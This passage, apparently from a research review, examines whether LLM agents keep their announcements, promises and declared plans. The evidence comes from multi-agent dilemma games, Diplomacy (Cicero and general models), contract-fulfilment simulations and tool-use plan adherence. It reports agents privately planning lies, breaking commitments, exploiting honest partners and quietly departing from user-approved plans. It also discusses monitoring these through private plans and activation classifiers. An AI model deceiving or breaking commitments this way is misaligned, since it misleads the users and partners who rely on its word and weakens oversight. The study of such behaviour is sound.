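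Shi and colleagues compare the three outputs and put each agent's round into one of four categories.

| Does the announcement match the plan? | Does the action match the announcement? | Category |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | fully honest |
| no | yes | intended deceptive |
| yes | no | impulsive deviation |
| no | no | premeditated deception |

In the second category, the agent planned to mislead the others and then did what it had announced anyway. The fourth is what a premeditated deviation means here: a broken announcement where the private plan already named a different action from the announced one. With *p* for the planned action, *m* for the announced one and *a* for the one taken,

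premeditation rate = (number of cases with *a* ≠ *m* and *m* ≠ *p*) / (number of cases with *a* ≠ *m*)

In the Diner's Dilemma, 96.6% of GPT-5.2's rounds were premeditated deviations and 0.1% were impulsive, so its premeditation rate was 96.6 / 96.7, or 99.9%. If a game has only two options, a plan and an action that both differ from the announcement must be the same. In a game with six options, an agent could plan to catch 5 fish, announce 3 and catch 4. The paper's text doesn't count such cases as premeditated because the plan did not predict the action, but its formula does, so the premeditation rates for the six-option games may be somewhat too high.

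The next table covers groups in which all five agents ran on the same model. It gives the share of announcements each model broke and, in brackets, the share of those breaks that were premeditated.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 96.7% (>99%) | 26.7% (98%) | 98.4% (>99%) |
| El Farol Bar | 49.3% (32%) | 36.6% (74%) | 98.6% (>99%) |
| Fishing | 74.2% (54%) | 53.8% (89%) | 10.1% (28%) |
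| Volunteer's Dilemma | 29.2% (4.5%) | 61.9% (44%) | 65.7% (87%) |
| Public goods | 25.5% (92%) | 19.8% (92%) | 87.6% (95%) |
| Weakest link | 15.3% (76%) | 0% | 25.0% (75%) |

No model kept or broke its announcements at a consistent rate across games. Claude Opus 4.6 kept all 1,000 of its announcements in the weakest-link game, where all players do best if everyone puts in full effort, but broke most of those it made in the Volunteer's Dilemma. Llama's rate ranged from 10.1% to 98.6%, and testing it only in the fishing game would have made it look reliable.

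Across all eighteen combinations, 79% of the broken announcements were premeditated. Fewer than half were premeditated for GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma and El Farol, Llama in the fishing game, and Claude in the Volunteer's Dilemma. Shi and colleagues treat only the first of these as an exception.

"Impulsive" is not always a fair name for the rest, because an agent sees the other four announcements before it acts, and they can give it a good reason to change course. For example, an agent might plan and announce that it would not volunteer, then find that nobody else is volunteering either. If it steps in, it breaks its announcement but saves everyone from losing 5. The typology gives the same label to an agent that announced it would volunteer and backed out after seeing two others volunteer, which also responded to new information, though less admirably.

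### Ten rounds of play

Shi and colleagues describe four patterns in how the rates moved over the ten rounds.

GPT-5.2 broke between 90% and 100% of its announcements in every round of the Diner's Dilemma, and Llama did about the same in El Farol. The Llama agents' payoffs show that they repeatedly announced they would go to the bar and then stayed home. In 1,000 chances to go, only one agent went, and only once. It earned 10 and the others earned nothing, although two of them could have gone every night.

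Other rates fell quickly. In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude agents broke all of their announcements in the first round, 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% in later rounds. In the public goods game, GPT-5.2's rate fell from 97% in the first round to 5% in the last, and Claude's fell from 100% to 8%.

The two match-rate curves for the public goods game look alike, but the agents behaved differently. Each player starts a round with 5 tokens and contributes some of them to a pool, which the game multiplies by 1.5 and divides equally. The average payoff is therefore 5 plus half the average contribution. GPT-5.2's average payoff fell from 5.12 to 5.03, so its average contribution fell from 0.24 tokens to 0.06. It had learned to announce that it would contribute nothing. Claude's average payoff rose from 5.00 to 6.07, so its average contribution rose from zero to about two tokens.

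The third pattern is a slower decline. Llama's rate in the weakest-link game fell from 72% to 10%, and Claude's in the fishing game fell from 95% to 41%. The fourth is an increase, which Shi and colleagues found only for GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma. Its rate rose from 10% to between 31% and 38% from the fourth round on. They suggest that the agents learned to free-ride once others had shown they were willing to volunteer. But the average payoff fell from −0.12 in the first round to −1.53 in the last, because more rounds ended with no volunteer.

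Llama's rate in the Volunteer's Dilemma doesn't fit any of the four patterns. It dropped from 98% to 41% after one round and then rose to about 70%.

### What the diners announced and what they ordered

At the all-Llama tables, the agents broke 98.4% of their announcements by announcing EXPENSIVE and then ordering cheap. They earned 2.99 on average, just under the 3.00 that five cheap diners get, so only about one order in a hundred was expensive. GPT-5.2 agents broke 96.7% of their announcements, mostly announcing CHEAP and then ordering expensive. They earned exactly 2.00, which means that every order was expensive. A monitor that counted broken announcements would have rated the two models about equally bad, even though the Llama agents almost always cooperated and earned about 50% more.

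The Llama agents got no obvious benefit from these announcements. Announcing EXPENSIVE gives nobody a reason to order cheap, whereas a diner who plans to order expensive might announce CHEAP in the hope that others will do the same. The agents don't seem to have become confused at the last step either, since their plans named the cheap dish from the start. The broken announcements left them with little trust in each other. They gave each other an average trust score of 1.07, where 1 means that the other player will definitely defect or lie, even though every one of them was ordering the cheap dish.

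Tables that mixed Claude and GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. Both models ordered expensive in practically every round and earned 2.00. In the first round, they falsely announced CHEAP about nine times in ten. By the fourth round, according to Shi and colleagues, both announced EXPENSIVE truthfully, and trust scores had risen from about 1.3 to about 4.0. Trust rose because the agents had become honest about defecting, even though their orders and payoffs had not changed.

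The appendix suggests that this change was less general than the paper implies. At tables with four GPT-5.2 agents and one Claude agent announcing first, the GPT agents deviated in 66% of all rounds and the Claude agent in 44%. An agent that lied in each of the first three rounds and never again would deviate in only 30%. With four Claude agents and one GPT agent, the rates were 10% for the Claude agents and 21% for the GPT agent, which fits the paper's description much better. GPT-5.2 agents in groups of their own never made the change. It seems that Claude agents tend to settle on announcing their real order, and that a GPT agent surrounded by them does the same.

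The result most relevant to deployment comes from placing a single Llama agent among four agents of another model. When it announced first, it earned 0.82 per round among GPT-5.2 agents, who earned 2.37 each, and 0.02 among Claude agents, who earned 2.62 each. When it announced last, after hearing everyone else, its payoffs fell to 0.23 with GPT-5.2 and −0.10 with Claude. Shi and colleagues attribute these results to Llama trusting the others and ordering cheap when they announce CHEAP, while GPT and Claude order expensive regardless.

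The figures don't fit well with the explanation that misplaced trust caused these losses. Two diners' payoffs differ by 5 when they order different dishes, so dividing the average payoff gap by 5 gives the share of rounds in which the Llama agent ordered cheap while the others ordered expensive. When it announced first, this share was 1.55 / 5 = 31% among GPT agents and 2.60 / 5 = 52% among Claude agents. The GPT agents deviated in 79% of rounds, so they were usually announcing CHEAP falsely. The Claude agents deviated in only 14%, so they must have mostly announced EXPENSIVE truthfully. Misplaced trust should therefore have led the Llama agent to order cheap more often among the GPT agents, but it did so less often.

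Other evidence supports the same explanation. The Llama agent rated the GPT agents' trustworthiness at 1.2 in the first five rounds and 1.8 in the last five. Its orders matched their announcements 52% of the time, which is about chance. At the all-Llama tables, agents heard EXPENSIVE from everyone and still ordered the cheap dish. A simpler explanation is that Llama 4 Maverick leans towards the cheap dish whatever it hears, which lowers its payoff when the others order the expensive one. Neither explanation fits the result for two Llama agents playing with three GPT agents. The Llama agents averaged a payoff of 4.38 against the GPT agents' 1.53, so they must have been the ones ordering the expensive dish.

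Payoffs differed between models in El Farol as well as in the restaurant bill game. The appendix to Shi and colleagues' paper shows a single Claude agent earning 7.40 per round among four Llama agents who earned almost nothing, though the paper describes the payoff gaps in El Farol as minimal. The Llama agents still announced that they were going but stayed home, which left the bar to Claude. This did not lower their own payoffs, since they would have earned zero anyway.

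This evidence supports the study's practical advice to test models together before deploying them together. Its theory about why Llama loses needs a further experiment, such as one that varies what the other models announce while holding their orders fixed.

### What a private plan is evidence of

The word "premeditated" suggests that the agent intended to deceive. The evidence for that is the agent's private plan, but Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the plan is also generated text and may not reflect the process that produces the action. They call their measure self-reported premeditation.

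The prompts show the plan to the agent again, labelled as its own, before it announces and once more before it acts. An agent that reads "Intended action: EXPENSIVE" just before choosing may order expensive partly because it read that text. The plan would then be a cause of the action, as an intention arguably should be. But the high premeditation rates do not show that the agent had settled on anything before it wrote the plan. An experimenter could test how much the text matters by replacing the plan with a different one between the steps.

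The wording of the planning prompt also matters. It contains an instruction to maximize payoff, followed by separate questions about what the agent will do and what it will say. A model could easily infer that the answers are supposed to differ. Companies don't normally give agents a chance to privately prepare public statements that differ from their plans, so these rates should not be read as estimates for ordinary use, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge.

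Claude Sonnet 4.5 invented a motive for an announcement it never made, which shows that a model can write a tidy strategic explanation after the fact. A plan written in advance is better evidence because it can turn out to be wrong. GPT-5.2's plans were often wrong. In a third of its El Farol rounds, it deviated from its announcement without having predicted this in its plan.

An agent's private reasoning can also fail to reveal a planned lie. Tirapongprasert and colleagues looked at rounds in which agents instructed to deceive had pledged to cooperate. The agent had chosen to defect in all but 25 of the 1,261 rounds. In those 25, it had chosen to cooperate, but simulated noise flipped its move. They trained one classifier on the words of the agent's private reasoning and another on the model's internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. They scored each by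 how often it ranked a random planned lie above a random sincere pledge. The classifier using the reasoning scored 0.50, which is chance, and the one using activations scored 1.00.

The activation classifier may have detected which word the agent was about to write, rather than an intention to deceive that was missing from the text. The researchers recorded the activations as the agent was stating its move, and all the planned lies ended in defection and all the sincere pledges in cooperation. The score for the written reasoning is also imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.36 to 0.65, because there were only 25 sincere cases. The result is a good reason not to rely on private reasoning alone to catch planned lies, but a weaker reason to think that activations reveal deceit.

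Whether a plan expresses an intention may matter less than it seems to someone monitoring agents. If an agent writes one action in its plan, announces another and then follows the plan, the plan was a useful warning either way. Monitors will have this warning only if agents keep writing down what they plan to do.

### How messages change repeated play

Besides checking whether agents do what they announce, one can compare games with and without messages to see how the messages affect play.

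Lorè and colleagues did this with 19,200 pairs of agents. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters played a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt, Harmony and Snowdrift. In Snowdrift, each player would rather defect against a cooperator but cooperate against a defector. The researchers presented every game in six settings, such as business, the environment or a team. Messages sharply reduced how often agents switched between actions, as the first section described, and the agents also cooperated more. In the prisoner's dilemma, the cooperation rate rose from 58.6% to 82.1% and the average payoff from 2.34 to 2.74. In the stag hunt, the average payoff rose from 3.38 to 4.37 out of a possible 5. This seems to support Farrell and Rabin's suspicion that talk achieves a good deal in a stag hunt over Aumann's conclusion that it achieves nothing.

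Individual models differ widely from these averages. Messages cut switching by 83.2 percentage points in Qwen 2.5 7B and 73.5 in Granite 3.3 8B, but by only 14.5 in Gemma 2 9B and 8.3 in Falcon 3 7B. Without messages, 91.5% of the Qwen agents and 83.2% of the Granite agents changed their action after every round. Often both partners switched between cooperating and defecting at the same time. Much of the messages' effect came from stopping this constant switching. Falcon agents did not show this pattern, and their payoffs in the stag hunt barely changed. Of the 96 combinations of model, game and setting, messages made play significantly steadier in 71 and less steady in five, all five in social or team settings.

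To test whether the content of messages mattered, the researchers replayed recorded games, replaced the latest message with other text, and calculated each model's expected rate of switching. In Qwen, the partner's real message reduced expected switching by 12.9 points compared with no message, while four unrelated sentences, beginning with "The sky is blue", reduced it by 7.4. In Falcon, the unrelated sentences reduced it slightly more than the real message did. But when the researchers presented the same sentences as a message from the partner, expected switching rose in all four models. Some of the reduction therefore comes from having any text there at all, and some, at least in Qwen, comes from what the partner says.

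The experiment did not check whether agents did what their messages said. An agent that promises to cooperate and then defects, ten times in a row, would count as perfectly stable. The rise in cooperation makes it unlikely that most agents broke their promises this way, but it doesn't show how often actions matched messages.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues measured broken commitments and varied the agents' motives through hidden personas. They ran fifteen games with messages and fifteen without for each pairing. Messages made honest agents more forgiving. After both players defected in a round, a neutral agent returned to cooperation 9% of the time without messages and 22% with them.

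Two games between neutral agents show how this can work. In the game without messages, one agent defected in the sixth round to test its partner. The partner retaliated just as the first agent returned to cooperating, and they stayed out of step until both gave up and defected for the rest of the game. The game with messages also had defections in two consecutive rounds, but one agent wrote that it hoped both could cooperate from then on, and in the next round they did. A message about future moves lets an agent end a cycle of retaliation that would continue if both agents only responded to past moves.

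The deceptive agents gained little from their messages in this game. Their partners saw the broken pledges and stopped cooperating, and both sides ended up with poor payoffs.

Lying raised a deceptive agent's payoff in a four-player game with a shared orchard. Each round, an agent either harvests apples or cleans up waste. Harvesters split the apples, and cleaners get nothing. Waste grows by 8 units a round and each cleaner removes 4, so two agents have to clean to keep the orchard healthy. One deceptive agent among three benevolent ones earned 3.76 per round without messages and 7.13 with them, while each benevolent agent's payoff fell from 2.14 to 1.38. Deceptive agents had pledged to clean in 43.1% of the rounds in which they harvested. The other agents cleaned more often when there were messages, which left more apples for the deceptive agent to harvest.

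The deceptive agents had personas with instructions to mislead, and all the agents ran on one 12-billion-parameter model, so the experiment doesn't show how often agents lie without being told to. It does help explain when breaking an announcement hurts the agent that does it. In a two-player prisoner's dilemma, the victim can punish the liar by defecting. In the orchard, an agent that stops cleaning to punish a liar hurts everyone, including the other honest agents. The Diner's Dilemma has the same structure, since a diner who has caught a companion lying about the steak still has to pay a fifth of its price.

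## Promises in negotiation

Promises in free negotiation are harder to check than the announcements in the previous section's games, which named one of a few options and could easily be compared with the move. "I'll help you in the north" could mean joining an attack or just staying out of the way. "I'll do that if Serbia falls" commits the speaker to nothing unless Serbia falls. An agent may also make a dozen promises to six partners in one round, some of which may conflict. So someone has to decide what the agent promised before checking whether it kept its word.

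Much of the evidence comes from Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players each command a European power. A player wins by controlling 18 supply centres, a majority of those on the map. Each turn starts with private negotiations between pairs of players, and nothing they say is binding. All players then submit their orders simultaneously, one for each unit (an army or a fleet). A unit can hold its position, move, or support another unit's move, including another player's. Players therefore spend much of the negotiation asking for support and promising it.

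### How Cicero tied its messages to its moves

In 2022, Meta's program Cicero became the first AI agent to play Diplomacy at a human level. It ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game in an online league. Unlike the agents in the previous section, it had separate components for writing messages and choosing moves. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes how the two were connected through an "intent", a set of planned actions for Cicero and the player it was writing to.

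The language model first had to learn how intents relate to messages. The researchers had about 40,000 human games with dialogue, and they labelled every message with the moves that a second model predicted from the dialogue. They trained this second model only on turns in which an automated lie detector found no deception. The language model then learned to write messages that fitted the labels. The researchers did not use the players' actual moves as labels because people lie and change their minds. A model trained on those moves might have learned to write "I won't attack Belgium" when given a plan to attack it.

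Meta's *CICERO* (2022), the company's announcement of the program, describes four steps during play:

1. Cicero predicted what every player would do, given the board and the conversations so far.
2. A planning algorithm refined these predictions and chose an intent for Cicero and its partner.
3. The language model wrote several candidate messages based on that intent.
4. Filters removed messages that were nonsensical, contradicted the intent or would have hurt Cicero's position, for example by revealing an attack to its victim.

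Cicero could therefore keep quiet about a planned attack, but its design gave it no way to plan a lie about the current turn. It still made mistakes. Experts judged 93% of its unfiltered messages in 126 situations to be consistent with its plan, compared with 76% for a language model that saw neither the intent nor the board. In another test, the contradiction filter caught 65% of contradictory messages.

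A message that was true when Cicero sent it could also become false later. Cicero recomputed its intent every time it sent or received a message, and at the end of the turn it played the latest one. Suppose Cicero is playing France and truthfully tells Germany that it plans to support a German move into Belgium. England then makes a better offer, and Cicero decides to send its army elsewhere. Unless Cicero writes to Germany again, Germany will move into Belgium without support.

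The conversation had only a weak hold on the final choice. Cicero chose the action *a* with the highest value of

*u*(*a*) + *λ* log *τ*(*a*)

where *u*(*a*) is the action's expected value, *τ*(*a*) is the probability that a human player would take it after the same conversation, and *λ* is 0.003. If one action was a hundred times less likely than another given what Cicero had said, it lost 0.003 × ln 100, or about 0.014, so a slightly larger gain in expected value was enough to make Cicero choose it. A much stronger hold would have been dangerous. Meta points out that an agent trained only to imitate humans could be told "I'm glad we agreed that you will move your unit out of Paris!" and might then move it, even if this was a blunder.

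Cicero's promises about later turns were even less tied to its plans. The planning algorithm supplied intents only for the current turn, and a model that imitated human players supplied the rest. If Cicero promised to help next year, it had no plan of its own to do so. Bakhtin and colleagues call Cicero "largely honest", which fairly describes what it said about the coming move.

### Broken commitments and lies among people and Cicero

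Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tested Cicero's communication in 24 games against people who knew they were facing a bot. Two to four people took part in each game, and Cicero played the remaining powers. Before each round of negotiation, the human players entered their planned orders. They then marked each message they sent as true, a lie or neutral, and flagged incoming messages they thought were lies. The researchers used Cicero's logged intents as its planned orders.

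A program translated each message into a formal description of the moves it mentioned. If a player committed to a move but left it out of their final orders, the program counted this as a broken commitment.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |
| Human to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| Cicero to human | 6,960 | 53 | 0.8% |
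| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.6% |

These are shares of all messages, not just promises, so they do not show that people kept 98% or 99% of their commitments. The researchers also hand-labelled a separate set of 8,878 utterances from human games, and half of these contained no information about moves that the labels could capture.

The program also made many errors. Experts read about 4,800 messages, of which it had flagged 39. They judged 20 of these deceptive and found 8 more that it had missed, so its precision was 0.51 (20 of 39) and its recall was 0.71 (20 of 28). People would still come out as breaking more commitments than Cicero if the program erred equally often on both, but the check pooled their messages and so can't show whether it did.

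Some of the errors came from conditional or vague promises. In one exchange, Italy wrote "I will do that if Serbia gets dislodged", which the program treated as an unconditional promise to move to Serbia. In another, Italy deceived Turkey by saying it was open to working together against Austria, but the program could not detect the deception because the message didn't mention a specific move.

The human players marked 5.3% of their messages to Cicero as lies (273 messages) and 2.0% of their messages to other people (45 messages), a ratio of less than three to one. Wongkamjan and colleagues report the rates as 3.7% and 0.6%, a ratio of about six to one, because they divide both counts by all the messages people sent. This exaggerates the difference, since people sent more than twice as many messages to Cicero as to other people.

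Lies and broken commitments are different, as the players' own labels show. When Germany asked whether they could keep Burgundy clear, France answered "Yes, we can do that", marked the message as true and then moved into Burgundy. France may have changed its mind after answering. Wongkamjan and colleagues count such cases as deception even without intent to deceive, because the listener still ends up with a false belief. In a sample of 1,611 messages, players had marked 75 as lies and experts identified 16, but only three messages were in both groups.

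The recipients were no better at spotting lies. In messages between people, they correctly identified only five. They flagged 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of other people's, although Cicero broke commitments about half as often per message as people did. Perhaps they distrusted Cicero because they could tell it was a bot, as they could fairly reliably by the end of a game.

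A player who promises one move after entering a different one has at least not yet planned to keep the promise, so the initial orders could have shown which broken commitments were premeditated deviations. The researchers used them to measure persuasion instead. They counted an attempt as successful when a player's final orders included a move that someone else had suggested and that was missing from the initial orders. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other people, and Cicero in 10.9% of its attempts. Each success was also a change of plan, and may have broken a promise to a third player.

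### General-purpose models as France

In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had ordinary language models play Diplomacy without the special training Cicero needed. The models were given a text description of the board, then negotiated and wrote orders. The model under test always played France, mostly against small models from Mistral.

Two copies of GPT-4o served as judges to track promises in eight games for each of four models. The first judge looked for promises in France's messages and sorted them into four types. If it found several, the researchers kept only the one it labeled with the highest confidence. The second judge compared that promise with France's next orders to decide whether France had kept it. The mean share of broken promises ranged from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi-K2, and the share varied greatly by type of promise.

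| Model | Defence | Neutrality | Offence | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

All four models often broke promises of joint attacks, and Kimi-K2 made many such promises, but this explains little of its high average rate of broken promises. If Kimi-K2 had made the four types of promise in the same proportions as Gemini, it would still have broken about 48% of them. The two models differed mainly in how often they broke promises of defence and neutrality.

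Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understood how promises would limit their strategy, making ones they could easily keep and breaking the most restrictive ones. A simpler explanation is that an agent can often keep a promise of neutrality or non-aggression by doing nothing, whereas a promise of support or a joint attack requires a specific order. The second judge's instructions listed failure to act as a way of breaking a promise, so a model that forgot its promises or often wrote faulty orders would produce the same pattern without any strategy.

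Promises of support are the hardest to judge. Suppose France promises to support a German army's move into Belgium, and Germany doesn't get the support. There are several possible reasons:

- France used the unit for something else.
- France wrote an order that the rules do not allow, and the software replaced it with an order to hold.
- France wrote a correct order, but a third player attacked the supporting unit and cut the support.
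- France wrote a correct order, but Germany never made the move.

France clearly chose to break its promise only in the first case. In the second, it failed to do what it said, though it may have tried. In the last two, it did its part. A judge that checks only whether Germany got its support would count all four as betrayals.

Faulty orders could explain many of the broken promises, but probably not all of them. The game software rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders, and only about half of the support orders in the wider set of games succeeded. The list of possible orders in the prompt also left out support for other players' units, so models that promised such support had to work out how to order it themselves. Even so, if a model had written every promised support order and half had failed, its rate of broken promises would have been around 50%. The observed rates were between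 66% and 76%.

The judges are another source of uncertainty. On 50 messages, GPT-4o agreed with itself 84% of the time across three settings for randomness. The kappa was 0.5, which means that agreement was halfway between the 68% expected by chance and 100%. Random errors of this size would not change the averages much. But this check would miss a mistake that the judge makes every time, and Duffy and colleagues report no comparison with human judges. The check was on messages, so it may also be weak evidence of how reliably the second judge decided whether France kept its promises.

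The first judge had broad instructions to treat "Let's..." and "We should..." as implicit agreements and to include conditional promises. Diplomacy players submit their orders simultaneously, so when France has promised to act only if Germany does, it has to write its orders before it knows whether Germany will act. Retaining only the most confidently identified promise reduces doubtful cases but leaves out most of what an agent said in a busy round. It may also favour explicit promises, which agents could keep more or less often than vague ones.

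The second judge looked only at the next set of orders, so it could miss a later betrayal. In one game, Kimi-K2, playing France, threatened Italy with war unless it withdrew two armies. It offered "peace with a secure Italian boot" and said it would move an army to Tuscany if Italy complied. Italy did everything France asked. A year and a half later in the game, France invaded Italy with the army in Tuscany. Duffy and colleagues call this a betrayal, which seems right, although France never said how long the peace would last.

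The models also had instructions to seek world domination and expand aggressively, so their rates don't show how often they would break promises in ordinary work. After each negotiation, the software prompted them to summarize privately which moves they had agreed to and whether they intended to carry them out. Researchers could use these summaries to separate planned betrayals from forgotten promises and failed orders, but the published rates come only from comparing messages with orders.

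### After the deal

Few experiments on bargaining over prices, resources or contracts check what agents do after they agree. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, is typical. It reports that the agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time, how many rounds they needed and how much value the deals created, but nobody had to deliver any goods. In *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), "breach" refers to an agent exceeding its own client's instructions, such as by accepting a price beyond the client's limit, rather than breaking a deal.

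Some experiments include a later step in which an agent can break the deal. In *Investigating and Extending Homans' Social Exchange Theory* (2025), agents negotiate trades and then decide how much to hand over. The prompt for the second decision includes a reminder that the deals are "not binding" and mentions partial fulfilment as an option, so it practically suggests breaking them.

In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had pairs of identical models cross a four-by-four board of red and blue squares. To enter a square, a player must use up a chip of its colour. One player starts with 14 red chips, the other with 14 blue ones, and both have two green chips for the goal. Players can agree to use their own chips for each other's moves, but either can refuse when the move comes. Reaching the goal is worth 20 points and each leftover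 chip is worth 5, so a player loses 5 points for each chip used to keep a promise.

Claude Haiku 4.5 failed to make 1% of its promised payments, Llama 4 Maverick 13%, GPT-4.1 23% and the small model Qwen3-30B 94%. The overall rate was 32%. Wyse and colleagues note that a player may fail to pay on purpose or because it lacks the chip. But a direct route takes six moves, ending on the green goal square, so two players taking such routes need at most ten chips of any one colour. A player with 14 chips of one colour could run out only if the players took long detours. A player might also lack the chip because it promised a colour it never had, which would be a mistake about its own resources.

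Wyse and colleagues also tested software-enforced contracts. When players negotiated in ordinary language and a judge model later decided which moves their agreement covered, both players reached the goal on 46% of the boards where each needed the other's help, compared with 61% without a contract. The researchers report that the judge's interpretations were highly accurate. They attribute the lower rate to agents relying too heavily on contracts that covered only part of the route and turning down the extra trades they still needed.

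The most detailed evidence on compliance comes from *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026). A customer and a caterer work under a contract for eleven weeks, alternating six payments with five deliveries. Ingredient prices can change, and some ingredients may spoil or never arrive. The model plays one side, and the other is a program that keeps to the contract until the model breaks it. The table shows how often each model was the first to break the contract, across 180 contracts.

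| Agent | As customer | As caterer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27.2% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44.4% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.0% | 28.9% |
| Complying program | 0% | 2.8% |

When the complying program plays a caterer, it sometimes fails because it can't get enough ingredients. Its 2.8% failure rate is a useful baseline for bad luck. The Diplomacy study has no such baseline. The models' failure rates were far higher, and they stayed high even for contracts that a competent caterer could fulfil 95% of the time.

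GPT-5.6 Sol typically paid on time until it had received all the food, then withheld the last payment. A customer that does this makes five of its six payments, or 83%, almost exactly GPT-5.6 Sol's average rate of compliance while its partner was complying. That rate makes it look fairly reliable, but it broke nine out of ten contracts. The caterer would care more about the broken contracts, because after delivering all the food it has nothing left to withhold in response to a missed payment.

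A preliminary analysis of the models' written reasoning classed 93.6% of the customers' breaches as deliberate, but only 55.6% of the caterers'. This makes sense, since a customer only has to decide to pay, while a caterer can also break a promise by planning badly. One Claude Opus 5 caterer delivered until the remaining payments no longer covered its ingredient costs, then stopped on purpose.

The prompts told the models to maximize their own payoff. When Sajja and colleagues added an instruction not to break the contract first, or told the models that they would deal with the same partner again, the rates fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%. Much of the default behaviour was therefore a response to being told to maximize payoff with no future dealings to consider.

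The models in this experiment broke contracts they had not negotiated. They might treat their own terms differently, just as models might treat their own announcements differently from the ones Shi and colleagues assigned. In a separate part of the study, the same three models negotiated their own contracts and reached agreement in 159 of 162 attempts. The obvious next experiment would be to have them carry out those contracts.

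## Declared plans in tool-use tasks

The caterers and Diplomacy players in the previous section could gain by breaking their word. An agent that fixes a bug or books a trip normally gains nothing by misleading the user, but it may still depart from the plan it wrote. It can lose track of the plan as the conversation grows, react to the latest error message instead of taking the next step, or find that a step is impossible.

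Users complain about agents departing from agreed plans. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to find 6,623 reports of agent failures in 163,487 Reddit posts. In 11.5% of these reports, the agent had departed from the expected course of work, such as a plan agreed with the user. One complaint, as the researchers paraphrased it, was "I approve the plan, then it quietly does something else." The 11.5% is a share of reported failures, so it doesn't show how often agents depart from plans.

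### Scoring a plan against a log

Suppose a user asks a travel-booking agent for a train to Leeds on Thursday. The agent declares a five-step plan, and its log then shows five actions: searching for trains, booking the 9:40, checking the calendar, searching for hotels and emailing the ticket.

| Declared step | Position in the log |
|---|---|
| 1. Search for trains | 1 |
| 2. Check the calendar | 3 |
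| 3. Book a train | 2 |
| 4. Add the journey to the calendar | never |
| 5. Email the ticket | 5 |

Plan adherence is the share of declared steps that the agent completes, which is 4/5 = 0.8 here. Order faithfulness is whether the agent takes the steps in the declared order. This agent fails a strict pass-or-fail test because it booked before checking the calendar and left out the fourth step.

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) uses a graded version. Its order score is the length of the longest series of planned steps that first appear in the right order, divided by the number of steps in the plan. The longest rising series in the positions 1, 3, 2 and 5 has three steps, so the order score is 3/5 = 0.6. Another score penalizes work outside the plan. The hotel search brings the number of different steps, declared or taken, to six, so this score is 5/6. The overall score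 is the geometric mean of the three scores, (0.8 × 0.6 × 5/6)<sup>1/3</sup> = 0.74.

Plan quality is how well the plan suits the goal and the available tools, whatever the agent does afterwards. The plan above is sensible because it has the agent check the calendar before paying. Without that step, an agent could follow the plan exactly and still book a train that clashes with a meeting.

### A plan the executor is free to ignore

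Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, tested three models on four sets of tasks: household chores in a text simulation (ALFWorld), websites (Mind2Web and WebArena) and bugs in open-source software (SWE-bench Verified). The model first chose one of four types of plan and wrote a plan of that type:

- A predefined plan is a fixed list that the agent will not change.
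- A sequential plan proceeds one step at a time, and the agent may revise the remaining steps.
- A hierarchical plan divides the goal into subgoals and those into steps.
- A search plan sets out several competing routes, from which the agent picks one.

The same model then received its plan as text and worked in a generic loop called ReAct, in which it reasons, takes one action, reads the result and repeats. The loop did not enforce the plan. A rule-based program checked whether the actions included every checkable step in the declared order, allowing extra actions in between. The table shows the percentage of runs that passed, averaged over three repetitions.

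| Benchmark | Model | Mean steps in plan | All plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek-V4 | 6.2 | 27.4 | 36.7 | 21.4 | 0.0 |
| | Qwen3.6 | 6.1 | 23.7 | 36.5 | 9.5 | 1.2 |
| | Gemma 4 | 7.6 | 21.5 | 49.6 | 4.8 | 0.0 |
| Mind2Web | DeepSeek-V4 | 4.8 | 44.6 | 39.2 | 31.2 | 10.0 |
| | Qwen3.6 | 4.8 | 36.1 | 31.5 | 17.9 | 8.6 |
| | Gemma 4 | 5.7 | 28.2 | 24.8 | 13.4 | 12.7 |
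| SWE-bench Verified | DeepSeek-V4 | 4.6 | 25.4 | 25.6 | 15.5 | 21.2 |
| | Qwen3.6 | 4.8 | 23.5 | 22.3 | 13.6 | 5.9 |
| | Gemma 4 | 5.6 | 12.1 | 13.3 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| WebArena | DeepSeek-V4 | 5.1 | 67.9 | 68.7 | 64.1 | 45.0 |
| | Qwen3.6 | 6.7 | 42.2 | 59.1 | 39.7 | 18.4 |
| | Gemma 4 | 5.6 | 61.4 | 65.9 | 53.9 | 52.3 |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 22–45%, which leaves out the higher rates on WebArena and doesn't fit Gemma's 12.1% on SWE-bench Verified. Oota and colleagues attribute the higher WebArena rates to short plans, averaging 3.3 to 3.8 steps, but their table gives averages of 5.1 to 6.7. Each model also had higher rates on WebArena than on the other benchmarks for plans of the same length. The checking program uses different matching rules for each benchmark, so the difference could come from the rules as well as the tasks.

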